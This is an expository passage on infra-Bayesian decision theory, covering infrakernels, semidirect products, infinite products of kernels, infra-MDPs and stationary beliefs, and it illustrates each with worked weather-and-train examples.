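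At the far end, the agent has no information about the weights at all. Its belief over two hypotheses is then sharp, and the adversary simply picks the worse one:

inf(h₁, h₂)(f) = min( h₁(f), h₂(f) ).

In set form, this means taking the union of the two sets, then the convex hull, closure and upper completion. It is the Knightian mixture of Aryal and colleagues, which has no weights. For the railway, the traveller's value falls to 0.2. The chance of lateness can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, including values such as 0.35 that neither hypothesis allows alone, because the adversary can mix the two.

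| Weight on the second hypothesis | Probability of lateness | Traveller's value | Taxi driver's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.3 (mixture) | 0.19 to 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 (infraprior) | 0.16 to 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| anything from 0 to 1 (union) | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A mixture of infinitely many hypotheses requires less than the definition of an infrakernel does. Each hypothesis is an isolated point, so pointwise convergence is automatic. A compact set contains only finitely many hypotheses, so shared almost-supports exist. The remaining condition is the Lipschitz bound, and a mixture needs only a finite average of the Lipschitz constants. If Lₙ is the Lipschitz constant of hypothesis n, the values of two payoffs under the mixture differ by at most Σ ζ(n)Lₙ times the distance between the payoffs. If that sum is finite, then for every ε > 0 all but finitely many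 hypotheses together contribute less than ε to it, and the almost-supports of the remaining ones combine into a single compact set.

In the example where hypothesis n allows scales from 1 to n, the Lipschitz constant Lₙ is n. If hypothesis n has probability 1/2ⁿ, the average Lipschitz constant is 2, so a loss of 1 is worth −2 and the mixture is a proper infradistribution. If the probabilities are proportional to 1/n², the average is infinite and a loss of 1 is worth minus infinity. A mixture only has to work with the agent's own prior, but an infrakernel has to work with every belief about its inputs, including the 1/n² one, so its definition requires a single Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs.

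The union of infinitely many hypotheses has no weights to limit the influence of extreme ones. Kosoy and Appel prove that the union is an infradistribution if the hypotheses share a Lipschitz bound and, for every ε, a compact ε-almost-support. For example, if hypothesis n is that the outcome is certainly the number n, any mixture of these hypotheses is an ordinary probability distribution over the numbers, but their union would be complete ignorance about the number, which is not an infradistribution.

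## The semidirect product

Pushing the weather belief through the lateness kernel gives a belief about the train but discards the weather. A traveller who cares only about arriving on time loses nothing by this. But suppose another traveller also dislikes waiting in the rain, and has these payoffs:

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wet | 0.6 | 0 |

To value them, the agent needs a joint belief about the weather and the train. With ordinary probabilities it would multiply. If the chance of rain is 0.3 and the chance of lateness in wet weather is 0.4, the chance of a wet day with a late train is 0.12. Kosoy and Appel's semidirect product does the same job for infradistributions. Given an infradistribution h over X and an infrakernel K from X to Y, it is the infradistribution h⋉K over X×Y with

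(h⋉K)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)( y ↦ f(x, y) ) ).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a fixed x, the function y ↦ f(x, y) is a payoff on Y alone, and K(x) gives it a worst-case value. The values for all x define a payoff on X, which h then evaluates.

In dry weather the chance of lateness q is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the traveller's expected payoff is 1 − 0.5q, which is 0.85 in the worst case, q = 0.3. In wet weather q is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the expected payoff is 0.6(1 − q), which is 0.12 in the worst case, q = 0.8. The chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5. With these worst cases, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.704 if the chance of rain is 0.2, and 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.485 if it is 0.5. The value of the traveller's day under the joint belief is the lower of the two, 0.485.

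As with the pushforward, the adversary makes its first choice knowing what its replies will achieve. If h is sharp, the adversary chooses x itself, but under the weather belief it chooses only the chance of rain.

The adversary can choose differently for each x. Suppose a gambler wins 1 if the train is late in dry weather or on time in wet weather, and nothing otherwise. The adversary then makes lateness as unlikely as it can in dry weather, with a chance of 0.1, and as likely as it can in wet weather, with a chance of 0.8. The gambler's expected winnings are 0.1 in dry weather and 0.2 in wet weather, so the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The adversary can choose differently for each x even in a direct product, the special case in which K(x) is the same belief for every x.

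The adversary's first choice, the chance of rain, also depends on which chances of lateness it can choose next. Suppose a payoff is 1 for a punctual train in dry weather, −1 for a late train in dry weather, and 0.6 in wet weather either way. The adversary can raise the chance of lateness on a dry day to 0.3, which makes dry weather worth 0.4, less than the 0.6 for wet weather. It therefore picks the lower chance of rain, and the payoff is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. If the chance of lateness on a dry day were always 0.1, dry weather would be worth 0.8 and the adversary would want as much rain as possible.

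The kernel acts like a conditional probability, since K(x) is the agent's belief about Y given x. If the points of X are hypotheses and the points of Y are observations, h⋉K describes which observations go with which hypothesis. A learner needs this information to update its beliefs about the hypotheses, and the pushforward doesn't contain it. Repeating the product, with a new kernel at each step, gives beliefs about whole histories.

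### Why the result is an infradistribution

Kosoy and Appel prove that h⋉K meets all five conditions in the definition of an infradistribution. On a finite X this takes a few lines. On an infinite X they first have to show that the inner function

g(x) = K(x)( y ↦ f(x, y) )

is bounded and continuous, because h has no value for it otherwise.

As before, g is bounded, because if the shared Lipschitz bound is M and f has size at most r, then g has size at most Mr.

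Continuity is harder to prove than it was for the pushforward, because moving x now changes both the belief K(x) and the payoff it evaluates. The proof handles these changes separately. Let xₙ converge to x, and write f(x, ·) for the payoff y ↦ f(x, y). If the payoff stays fixed at f(x, ·), then K(xₙ)(f(x, ·)) converges to K(x)(f(x, ·)) by pointwise convergence. It remains to show that K(xₙ)(f(xₙ, ·)) is close to K(xₙ)(f(x, ·)) when n is large.

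For this, Kosoy and Appel use an estimate from *LBIT Proofs 1*, the first of the proof appendices to their extended theory. Suppose an infradistribution has Lipschitz constant L, and a compact set C determines it up to ε. If two payoffs u and v differ by at most δ on C and by at most d anywhere, their values differ by at most Lδ + εd. The proof uses a third payoff w that equals v on C and stays within δ of u everywhere. Going from u to w changes the value by at most Lδ. Going from w to v changes it by at most ε times the gap between them, because they agree on C. The appendix gets w from Michael's selection theorem, which provides a continuous choice of one point from each of a family of sets. Cutting v off wherever it goes more than δ above or below u also gives a suitable w, and the gap between w and v is then at most d.

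The points xₙ and their limit x form a compact set of inputs, so the third condition on an infrakernel gives one compact set D of outputs that determines every K(xₙ) up to ε. The payoff f is uniformly continuous on the product of these two compact sets. For large n, then, f(xₙ, ·) and f(x, ·) differ by at most ε on D and by at most 2r elsewhere. Their values under K(xₙ) therefore differ by at most Mε + 2rε, which can be made as small as we like, so g is continuous.

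The five conditions now follow in turn:

- Monotone: raising f raises or preserves the value of each f(x, ·), which raises or preserves the value under h.
- Concave: each K(x) gives a mixture of two payoffs at least the mixture of their values. Since h is monotone and concave too, the inequality survives the outer step.
- Normalised: both steps send the constants 0 and 1 to themselves.
- Lipschitz: as for the pushforward, the constant is at most M times that of h.
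- Nearly determined by a compact set: the argument for the pushforward carries over, except that the two payoffs now have to agree on C×D, where C nearly determines h and D nearly determines K(x) for every x in C.

### The set form and selection functions

In the set form, the adversary chooses a complete plan in advance. It picks an a-measure (m, b) from H and a selection function s, which assigns to every x an a-measure s(x) from the set K(x). In the weather and train example, only the extreme plans matter. There are two extreme probabilities of rain, two of lateness in dry weather and two of lateness in wet weather, which give eight joint distributions. Finding the lowest of the eight expected payoffs takes three comparisons in the functional form, one for each kind of weather and one for the probability of rain.

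Each s(x) may have its own guaranteed payoff. To account for this, Kosoy and Appel add one extra point to Y, at which every payoff function has the value 1. An a-measure over Y then becomes an ordinary measure over the enlarged space, with its guaranteed payoff as the mass on the extra point. The adversary's plan is now a measure m over X and a measure s(x) for each x, and these multiply as in ordinary measure theory. The product has some mass on pairs (x, y) and some on pairs of an x with the extra point. Merging all pairs of the second kind into a single point gives a point whose mass is the guaranteed payoff that the second step contributes.

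For example, suppose the agent attaches a guaranteed payoff of 0.1 to the forecast with a 0.5 chance of rain, and another 0.1 to the 0.8 chance of lateness in wet weather. If the adversary chooses both of these, and a 0.3 chance of lateness in dry weather, the product has these masses:

| | On time | Late | Extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Wet | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The mass of 0.05 on the extra point is the second guarantee, weighted by the chance of rain. The guarantee on the forecast is added in full, which gives the joint a-measure a guaranteed payoff of 0.15. The traveller who dislikes rain expects 0.485 from the first two columns, so 0.635 in total with the guaranteed payoff. This is still the adversary's best plan. Taking the lower chance of lateness in wet weather would raise the value of a wet day from 0.22 to 0.36, and taking the lower chance of rain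 would raise the total to 0.724.

Writing m⋉s for the a-measure that results from multiplying and merging, the set form is

H⋉K = { (m⋉s) + (0, b) : (m, b) in H and s a selection function },

up to the usual convex hull, closure and upper completion. The value of such an a-measure on f is an integral over X plus b, and the integrand at x is the value that s(x) gives to f(x, ·).

Because of this integral, s has to be measurable when X is infinite. It can't always be continuous, even if the kernel and the payoff are. Suppose the input x is rainfall between 0 and 20 mm, and the chance that a train is late is between 0.1 and 0.3 whatever the rainfall. Let the payoff be 0 if the train is on time and 10 − x if it is late. Below 10 mm, lateness is good for the agent, so the adversary picks 0.1. Above 10 mm, lateness is bad for the agent, so the adversary picks 0.3. The adversary's choice jumps at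 10 mm, but the inner value doesn't, because lateness makes no difference to the payoff there.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the set form and the functional form give the same expectations, so the adversary gains nothing by waiting to see x before it chooses its reply. One direction is immediate, because whatever a-measure s(x) the adversary picks, its value on f(x, ·) is at least K(x)(f(x, ·)), and integrating over X preserves the inequality.

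For the other direction, the adversary needs a measurable selection that attains the minimum at every x. Each K(x) contains at least one minimising a-measure, and the axiom of choice allows picking one for every x, but the resulting function need not be measurable. The classical remedy is the selection theorem of Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski, which *Remarks on the existence of measurable selectors* (2021) generalises. The usual form of the theorem concerns nonempty closed subsets F(x) of a Polish space. If the set of x for which F(x) meets U is measurable for every open set U, then there is a measurable function that picks a point from each F(x). Taking F(x) to be the set of minimising a-measures in K(x) gives the adversary its measurable selection.

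The definition also requires the scales and guaranteed payoffs of the s(x) to have an upper bound, so that the joint a-measure is finite. This doesn't change the minimum the adversary can reach. The scales never exceed the shared Lipschitz bound M. If payoffs have size at most r, the measure part of an a-measure contributes at least −Mr, while the minimum is at most Mr, so an a-measure with a guaranteed payoff above 2Mr cannot be the minimiser.

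### Projecting back to the first step

Forgetting the second coordinate of an ordinary joint distribution μ⋉k always returns μ. For example, if μ describes the weather and k describes how the train depends on it, adding the train to the model doesn't change the chance of rain. When μ is an infradistribution, forgetting the second coordinate of μ⋉k can return something other than μ.

Let pr_X be the map that sends (x, y) to x, and let f be a payoff on X alone. Pushing the joint belief forward along pr_X gives

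(pr_X)∗(h⋉K)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)(f(x)) ).

Since f(x) doesn't depend on y, it is a constant inside K(x). If every K(x) is C-additive, then K(x)(f(x)) = f(x), so the right-hand side is h(f) and the projection returns h exactly. The lateness kernel is crisp, and therefore C-additive, so the joint belief still puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.5.

The simplest failure uses a space Y with a single point, so that the second step has nothing to decide. A payoff on this space is just a number c. For every x, let

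K(x)(c) = min(2c, 1).

This is an infradistribution because it is monotone and concave, sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and has Lipschitz constant 2. Its two extreme minimal points are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the adversary can either double the agent's payoff or replace it with a guaranteed 1.

Under h⋉K, the constant payoff 1/2 has value 1, although its value under h is 1/2. A constant loss of 1 has value −2. The distortion can also hide differences that affect the value under h. If an agent earns 1 in dry weather and 0.5 in wet weather, the weather belief alone gives a value of 0.75. After the second step, both kinds of weather are worth 1, so the value is 1 regardless of the chance of rain.

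C-additivity is also necessary for the projection to return h for every h. When h is certainty about a point x, the projection assigns f the value K(x)(f(x)), which equals f(x) for every payoff f only if K(x)(c) = c for every constant c. A particular h may need less, because it may not depend on the inputs where K fails to be C-additive.

A 1-Lipschitz kernel is also enough for an agent whose payoffs never exceed 1. For c between 0 and 1, concavity and normalisation give K(x)(c) ≥ c, while a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives K(x)(c) ≤ c, so K(x)(c) = c. For negative c the two inequalities swap, and equality still holds. The kernel can therefore change only constants above 1. For example, K(x)(c) = min(c, 1) is 1-Lipschitz, but it maps a constant payoff of 3 to 1. For the kernels with jumps in *Proofs Theorem 1*, an appendix to Kosoy and Appel's later work, the projection can exceed h but never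 fall below it.

### Projecting to the second step

Forgetting the first coordinate instead gives the pushforward through K. If f depends only on y, then f(x, ·) is the same payoff for every x, and

(pr_Y)∗(h⋉K)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)(f) ) = K∗(h)(f).

For the traveller who earns 1 for a punctual train and 0 for a late one, whatever the weather, the joint belief gives 0.45, as the pushforward did. The two agree for every infrakernel, C-additive or not, because both apply the same two steps to the same payoff.

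The semidirect product h⋉K is also the pushforward of h through a kernel from X to X×Y that keeps a copy of its input. At x, the agent is certain of x and believes K(x) about y, so the kernel sends a payoff f on pairs to K(x)(f(x, ·)). This kernel satisfies pointwise convergence exactly when g is continuous.

### Which properties the product preserves

If h and every K(x) share one of the named properties, h⋉K has it too. In most cases this follows from tracking scales and guaranteed payoffs. Suppose the adversary picks a measure m with scale λ and guaranteed payoff b, then replies to each x with an a-measure of scale λ(x) and guaranteed payoff b(x). The joint a-measure has scale ∫λ(x) dm(x) and guaranteed payoff b + ∫b(x) dm(x).

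| Property of h and every K(x) | Effect on the joint a-measure |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b and every b(x) are 0, so the joint guarantee is 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | λ(x) + b(x) = 1, so joint scale and guarantee add up to λ + b = 1 |
| 1-Lipschitz | λ and every λ(x) are at most 1, so the joint scale is at most 1 |
| C-additive | λ and every λ(x) are 1, so the joint scale is 1 |
| Crisp | the joint scale is 1 and the joint guarantee is 0 |

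The joint belief keeps the properties that h and K share. For example, if h is crisp and K is C-additive, the joint belief is C-additive but need not be crisp. Without the 1-Lipschitz property, the factor by which payoffs are scaled can grow with each step. Two successive steps that each send a constant payoff c to min(2c, 1) together send it to min(4c, 1), so a constant payoff of 1/4 has the value 1.

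Sharpness takes more work to prove. Suppose h lets the adversary pick any point of a compact set C, and K(x) lets it pick any point of a compact set C(x). The joint belief gives f its minimum over all pairs (x, y) with x in C and y in C(x). For example, if the weather may be dry or wet, and trains are always punctual in dry weather but may be late in wet weather, the adversary can choose from three pairs. On infinite spaces, Kosoy and Appel have to show that the set of pairs is compact. To do this, they use pointwise convergence and well-chosen payoffs to prove that C(x) varies continuously with x in the Hausdorff distance.

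Let xₙ converge to x, and suppose first that infinitely many of the sets C(xₙ) contain a point at least ε away from C(x). Take a payoff that is 1 on C(x) and falls to 0 at distance ε. Its minimum over C(x) is 1, but its minimum over C(xₙ) is 0 for infinitely many n, which contradicts pointwise convergence.

Now suppose instead that, for infinitely many n, some point of C(x) is at least ε away from C(xₙ). Since C(x) is compact, we can choose finitely many of its points so that every point of C(x) is within ε/2 of one of them. For each chosen point, take a payoff that is 0 there, rises to 1 at distance ε/2, and stays at 1 beyond that. Each payoff has a minimum of 0 over C(x), but at least one of them is 1 on all of C(xₙ) for infinitely many n, which is again a contradiction.

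It follows that the set of pairs is closed and that the sets C(x) for x in C have a compact union. The set of pairs is a closed subset of the product of C with this union, so it is compact and the joint belief is sharp. As with the pushforward, this argument requires both steps to be sharp.

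## From one-step transitions to whole histories

A semidirect product adds one step to a belief, and repeating it gives a belief about a whole history. Suppose the chance of rain today is between 0.2 and 0.5, as before. The chance that the next day is wet is between 0.1 and 0.3 after a dry day, and between 0.4 and 0.6 after a wet one. A roofer earns 1 if today, tomorrow and the day after include two dry days in a row, and 0 otherwise.

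We can value this payoff by working back from the last day. If today and tomorrow are both dry, the roofer earns 1 whatever happens next. If today is dry and tomorrow is wet, the roofer earns nothing. The chance of a dry day after a dry day is at least 0.7, so a dry day today is worth 0.7. If today is wet, the roofer needs the next two days to be dry, which is worth 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The adversary then picks the higher chance of rain for today, so the payoff is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.49.

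Working backwards takes at most seven comparisons, one for each point where the adversary has a choice, instead of a search through 2^7 = 128 extreme plans.

### Folding many kernels into one

The values 0.7 and 0.28 come from a single kernel that takes today's weather as input and returns a belief about the next two days, so they don't depend on the belief about today. Kosoy and Appel prove that any finite sequence of steps can be combined into one kernel in this way.

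Let X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on be Polish spaces, and let Kₙ be an infrakernel from X₀×…×Xₙ to Xₙ₊₁, so that each step can depend on everything before it. The folded kernels start with K:₀ = K₀ and continue with

K:ₙ₊₁(x₀) = K:ₙ(x₀) ⋉ ( (x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) ↦ Kₙ₊₁(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) ).

Multiplying h by K₀, then K₁, and so on up to Kₘ gives the same belief as multiplying h once by K:ₘ. With two steps, for example, both routes give a payoff f the value

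h( x₀ ↦ K₀(x₀)( x₁ ↦ K₁(x₀, x₁)( x₂ ↦ f(x₀, x₁, x₂) ) ) ).

The harder part of the proof is showing that each K:ₙ is an infrakernel. If K:ₙ has shared Lipschitz bound M and Kₙ₊₁ has shared Lipschitz bound M′, then MM′ is a bound for K:ₙ₊₁. To get shared almost-supports, Kosoy and Appel split the permitted error between the two stages. Given a compact set of starting points, they choose a compact set C that determines K:ₙ up to ε/(2M′), then a compact set D that determines Kₙ₊₁ up to ε/(2M) for every history that begins in the given set and continues in C. By the same estimate as for a single product, C×D determines K:ₙ₊₁ up to ε. A similar argument gives pointwise convergence.

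### Infinite histories

Some payoffs depend on infinitely many steps. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 if tomorrow is dry, 1/4 if the next day is dry, 1/8 if the day after that is dry, and so on. We can't evaluate this payoff directly with any K:ₙ, because each K:ₙ is a belief about x₁ to xₙ₊₁ only.

Kosoy and Appel therefore cut the payoff off and assume the worst about the rest. They choose a nonempty compact set Cᵢ in each space Xᵢ and define

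fₙ(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) = inf { f(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₂, yₙ₊₃, …) : yᵢ in Cᵢ for every i }.

The infinite product is then the limit

K:∞(x₀)(f) = lim K:ₙ(x₀)(fₙ) as n → ∞.

If every Kₙ is C-additive, the limit exists, K:∞ is a C-additive infrakernel, and the choice of the sets Cᵢ makes no difference. K:∞ is also crisp if every Kₙ is crisp, and sharp if every Kₙ is sharp.

The weather chain illustrates this independence. Starting from a dry day, we can let every Cᵢ be {dry, wet}, and the worst continuation is then permanent rain. We can also let every Cᵢ be {dry}, which makes permanent dry weather the only continuation.

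| Days before the cut | Value if the rest is wet | Value if the rest is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3500 | 0.8500 |
| 2 | 0.5025 | 0.7525 |
| 3 | 0.5754 | 0.7004 |
| 5 | 0.6292 | 0.6604 |

The gap between the columns halves with each day, so both have the same limit. To find it, let v(dry) and v(wet) be the values of the whole payoff after a dry day and after a wet day. The adversary always picks the highest chance of rain, which gives

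v(dry) = ½ ( 0.7 (1 + v(dry)) + 0.3 v(wet) ),
v(wet) = ½ ( 0.4 (1 + v(dry)) + 0.6 v(wet) ).

The solution is v(dry) = 11/17, or about 0.647, and v(wet) = 8/17, or about 0.471.

On finite spaces, one could take the infimum over all continuations without using the sets Cᵢ. On larger spaces, the resulting fₙ may be discontinuous. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be real numbers and let the payoff be |x₁x₂ − 1|, capped at 1. When x₁ is not 0, choosing x₂ = 1/x₁ makes the payoff 0, but when x₁ is 0, the payoff is 1 for every x₂. The infimum over all x₂ therefore jumps at x₁ = 0, so an infradistribution cannot assign it a value. If x₂ must lie between −10 and 10, the infimum is 1 − 10|x₁| when |x₁| ≤ 1/10 and 0 otherwise, which is continuous.

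### Why the limit exists

In the proof, C-additivity gives every kernel a Lipschitz constant of 1, so errors don't grow from step to step. It also ensures that later steps leave the value of a settled payoff unchanged.

Fix a starting point x₀, a payoff f of size at most r, and a small ε. Choose a compact set A₁ that determines K₀(x₀) up to ε/2. Then choose a compact set A₂ that determines the next step up to ε/4 for every x₁ in A₁, and continue with ε/8, ε/16 and so on. Since the Lipschitz constants are all 1, these errors add up, so A₁×…×Aₙ₊₁ determines K:ₙ(x₀) up to ε for every n.

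Two choices of sets for the tail, Cᵢ and C′ᵢ, give two versions of fₙ. The product of all the unions Aᵢ ∪ Cᵢ ∪ C′ᵢ is compact, so f is uniformly continuous on it, and histories in this product that agree for long enough have payoffs within ε of each other. For large n, the two versions of fₙ therefore differ by at most ε on A₁×…×Aₙ₊₁ and by at most 2r elsewhere. Their values under K:ₙ(x₀) then differ by at most ε + 2rε, which we can make as small as we like.

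Nearly the same argument shows that the sequence converges. If m > n and both are large, the values of fₘ and fₙ under K:ₘ(x₀) are within ε + 2rε of each other. Since fₙ depends only on the first n + 1 steps, C-additivity implies that it has the same value under K:ₘ(x₀) as under K:ₙ(x₀). The value of fₘ under K:ₘ(x₀) is therefore within ε + 2rε of the value of fₙ under K:ₙ(x₀), so the sequence is Cauchy.

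Without C-additivity, the limit can fail to exist. For example, if we repeat the earlier step that sends a constant payoff c to min(2c, 1), the value after n steps is min(2ⁿc, 1). As n grows, this value reaches 1 for every positive c and falls without bound for every negative c.

C-additivity also makes the infinite product agree with its finite stages. If a payoff depends only on x₀ to xₙ₊₁, cutting it off after that point doesn't change it, and later kernels don't change its value. Projecting h⋉K:∞ onto x₀ to xₙ₊₁ therefore gives h⋉K:ₙ. No other infradistribution over infinite histories has these projections, because on a compact set every continuous payoff is close to one that depends on finitely many steps. The corresponding result in probability theory is the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which constructs a distribution over infinite histories from a sequence of Markov kernels.

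### Payoffs between 0 and 1

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 is enough. It forces K(x)(c) = c for every constant c in that range, as shown for the projection of the semidirect product. The proof requires only that constants keep their value, not the stronger rule that adding c to any payoff adds c to its value.

Kosoy and Appel later weakened the condition further to allow the kernels with jumps described earlier. These kernels may raise a constant but never lower it, and they send 1 to 1. The value of a payoff settled at step n can then rise at every later step, but it still converges because it can never exceed 1.

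The tails complicate this argument because fₙ takes the worst case only within the sets Cᵢ, and a later stage may bring in worse outcomes. Kosoy and Appel handle this with their Almost-Monotone Lemma, which shows that, for a suitable choice of Cᵢ, the sequence K:ₙ(x₀)(fₙ) never falls more than 4ε‖f‖ below a value it has already reached. The sequence therefore can't keep oscillating by more than that, and ε is arbitrary. The theorem also covers payoffs of any size, though the limit may then be infinite.

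Under the weaker condition, exact agreement with the finite stages no longer holds. In the earlier example, a process stops with probability 0.5 and gives the agent a reward of 1. If this happens at every step, a constant payoff c has the value 1 − (1 − c)/2ⁿ after n steps. In the limit every payoff has the value 1, since the process is certain to stop eventually.

### Infra-MDPs and infra-POMDPs

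So far the agent has only watched. Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent that acts by means of a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. An infra-MDP replaces these probabilities with an infrakernel. It consists of

- a Polish space S of states and a Polish space A of actions,
- an infradistribution h over S for the starting state,
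- a crisp infrakernel K from S×A to S.

In an infra-POMDP (the PO stands for "partially observable"), the agent sees observations from a space O rather than the state itself. The crisp infrakernel K goes from S×A to S×O, so each action produces both a new state and an observation.

Robust reinforcement learning already has a similar model, the robust MDP. Aryal and colleagues explain that it has a set of possible transition kernels or reward functions, and that the agent looks for a policy that does well against the least favourable one.

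The infinite product turns such a model into a belief about histories once we fix a policy π, which maps each finite sequence of actions and observations to the next action. At each step, the agent takes the action that π prescribes with certainty, and K then determines the observation and the new state:

Kₙ^π(s₀, a₁, o₁, s₁, …, aₙ, oₙ, sₙ) = the belief that a = π(a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), followed by K(sₙ, a).

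Multiplying h by the infinite product of these kernels gives a belief about states, actions and observations. Projecting away the states leaves a belief Θ(π) about actions and observations. The projection has to come last because the adversary's choices can depend on states the agent never observes. Kosoy and Appel call the map Θ from policies to beliefs a belief function. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

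For example, suppose a trader sees today's weather and decides whether to hold tomorrow's market outdoors, where it earns 10 in dry weather and 4 in wet, or indoors, where it earns 7 in any weather. Here the action affects the payoff but not the weather. After a dry day, an outdoor market is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and after a wet day it is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. So consider the policy of trading outdoors after a dry day and indoors after a wet one. If today is dry, this policy's total over the next two days is worth

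0.7 × (10 + 8.2) + 0.3 × (4 + 7) = 16.04.

Always trading outdoors is worth 15.86, and always trading indoors is worth 14.

This calculation is simple for crisp kernels because K(c + af) = c + aK(f) for a ≥ 0. Here c is the money already earned and a is the discount on future earnings, and both can be taken outside the expectation. The agent can then value each state once, rather than once for every history that leads to it.

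Kosoy and Appel also prove that, with a crisp transition kernel, the agent's policy matters only through the actions the agent actually takes. The broader kernels with jumps allow the policy to matter in other ways. For example, a state can specify the entire future, including the agent's actions. If the agent takes a different action, the process ends with the maximum payoff. The adversary therefore avoids futures that the policy would contradict, so the agent can rule out a bad future by being disposed to contradict it.

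### Choosing afresh or choosing once

Step-by-step composition lets the adversary make a new choice at every step. Whether it should have this freedom depends on what the agent is uncertain about. An example is two flips of a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, with a payoff of 1 if the flips differ.

If the adversary chooses afresh at each flip, it can see the first result before choosing the probability of heads for the second flip. It chooses 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. In both cases the second flip differs from the first with probability 0.4, so the expected payoff is 0.4.

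If the coin has one unknown bias p, the flips differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is lowest at the ends of the interval, where it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The minimum is still 0.48 if the bias can change between flips but the adversary must pick both biases in advance. It falls to 0.4 only if the adversary can choose the second bias after seeing the first flip.

The difference grows with the number of steps. A payoff of 1 for ten perfectly alternating flips is worth 0.4⁹, or about 0.00026, if the bias is chosen afresh at each flip. If the same bias applies to all ten flips, the payoff is worth 2 × 0.24⁵, or about 0.0016, about six times as much.

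An infra-POMDP can represent a fixed bias p by making p part of the hidden state. The starting belief is then total ignorance about p between 0.4 and 0.6. The transition kernel flips a coin with bias p and leaves p unchanged. The adversary therefore chooses p only once, at the start, and the calculation gives 0.48.

An agent that doesn't know which description is right can safely assume that the adversary chooses the bias afresh at every flip. The adversary could choose the same bias each time, so any value guaranteed against fresh choices also holds for a fixed bias. But the guaranteed value may be much lower than necessary. Researchers studying robust MDPs usually make the fresh-choice assumption too, which they call "rectangularity", because it lets the agent plan backwards one step at a time.

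### Stationary beliefs

Under suitable conditions, an ordinary Markov chain settles into a stationary distribution, which one more step leaves unchanged. Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart for crisp infrakernels from a space X to itself. Give X a metric in which no two points are more than 1 apart. Suppose there is a constant c < 1 such that, for all x and x′,

d(K(x), K(x′)) ≤ c d(x, x′),

where the distance on the left is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of probability distributions. Then exactly one crisp infradistribution S satisfies K∗(S) = S, and repeatedly pushing any crisp belief through K leads to it.

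In the weather chain, we can set the distance between dry and wet to 1. The distance between two distributions over the weather is then the difference between their chances of rain. The chance of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 after a dry day and from 0.4 to 0.6 after a wet day. Each point of one range is at most 0.3 from the nearest point of the other, so the condition holds with c = 0.3.

If the chance of rain today is p, the chance tomorrow is between 0.1 + 0.3p and 0.3 + 0.3p. A stationary interval from a to b must therefore satisfy a = 0.1 + 0.3a and b = 0.3 + 0.3b, which gives a = 1/7 and b = 3/7. The weather belief in the running example approaches this interval quickly:

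| Day | Lowest chance of rain | Highest chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.2000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.1600 | 0.4500 |
| 2 | 0.1480 | 0.4350 |
| 3 | 0.1444 | 0.4305 |
| Limit | 0.1429 | 0.4286 |

The theorem works because pushing two crisp beliefs through K multiplies the distance between them by at most c. If f is a payoff between −1 and 1 with slope at most 1, then by the contraction condition x ↦ K(x)(f) has slope at most c. Since no two points are more than 1 apart, this function is a constant plus c times another such payoff. Adding a constant to a payoff or multiplying it by c does the same to its value under a crisp belief, so the values of x ↦ K(x)(f) under two crisp beliefs differ by at most c times the distance between the beliefs. Banach's fixed-point theorem then shows that repeatedly pushing a belief through K leads to a unique fixed point. The theorem also holds if the contraction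 appears only after some fixed number of steps, because folding turns those steps into one kernel.

The condition fails if the weather alternates between dry and wet each day, because K keeps the two states at distance 1. Every interval symmetric around 0.5 is then stationary, and a belief that today is certainly dry alternates forever. The condition also fails for a hidden coin bias that never changes, since every belief about the bias is stationary.

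Appel later found a construction that doesn't need the contraction condition. On a compact space, it starts from total ignorance and repeatedly pushes it through K. The set of possibilities never grows, and its limit is the least informative stationary belief. For the weather chain, the intervals are 0 to 1, then 0.1 to 0.6, then 0.13 to 0.48, and they approach the same 1/7 to 3/7. For strictly alternating weather, the belief remains total ignorance. A small change in the kernel can change the limit abruptly. If K moves every point of a square a fraction 1/n of the way to the centre, the limit is certainty about the centre, however large n is, but if K moves nothing, the limit is total ignorance about the square.

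The stationary interval for one day's weather is the same whether the adversary chooses the transition probabilities once or every day. If they are unknown but fixed, with a chance q of rain after a dry day and r after a wet one, the long-run chance of rain is q/(1 − r + q), which also ranges from 1/7 to 3/7. The two assumptions give different answers only for payoffs that depend on several days together.

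### What an agent can learn

An agent that bets repeatedly on the coin can use its experience only if the coin's behaviour is stable. Suppose it always bets on the side that has come up more often so far. With one fixed bias, it wins at least half its bets in the long run, because it eventually identifies the likelier side if there is one. If the adversary can choose the bias afresh at each flip, it can give the agent's side a probability of 0.4 every time, so past flips don't help.

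The two assumptions also differ in how much a program may have to store. Aryal and colleagues built a learner that stores a finite list of a-measures over histories. Updating on an observation never adds to the list, because the update is linear. If the coin's bias is fixed at either 0.4 or 0.6, two a-measures are enough for any number of flips. If the adversary could switch between the biases at every flip, n flips would involve 2ⁿ − 1 choices, and the list could need 2^(2ⁿ − 1) entries. Working backwards with a transition kernel avoids storing such a list.

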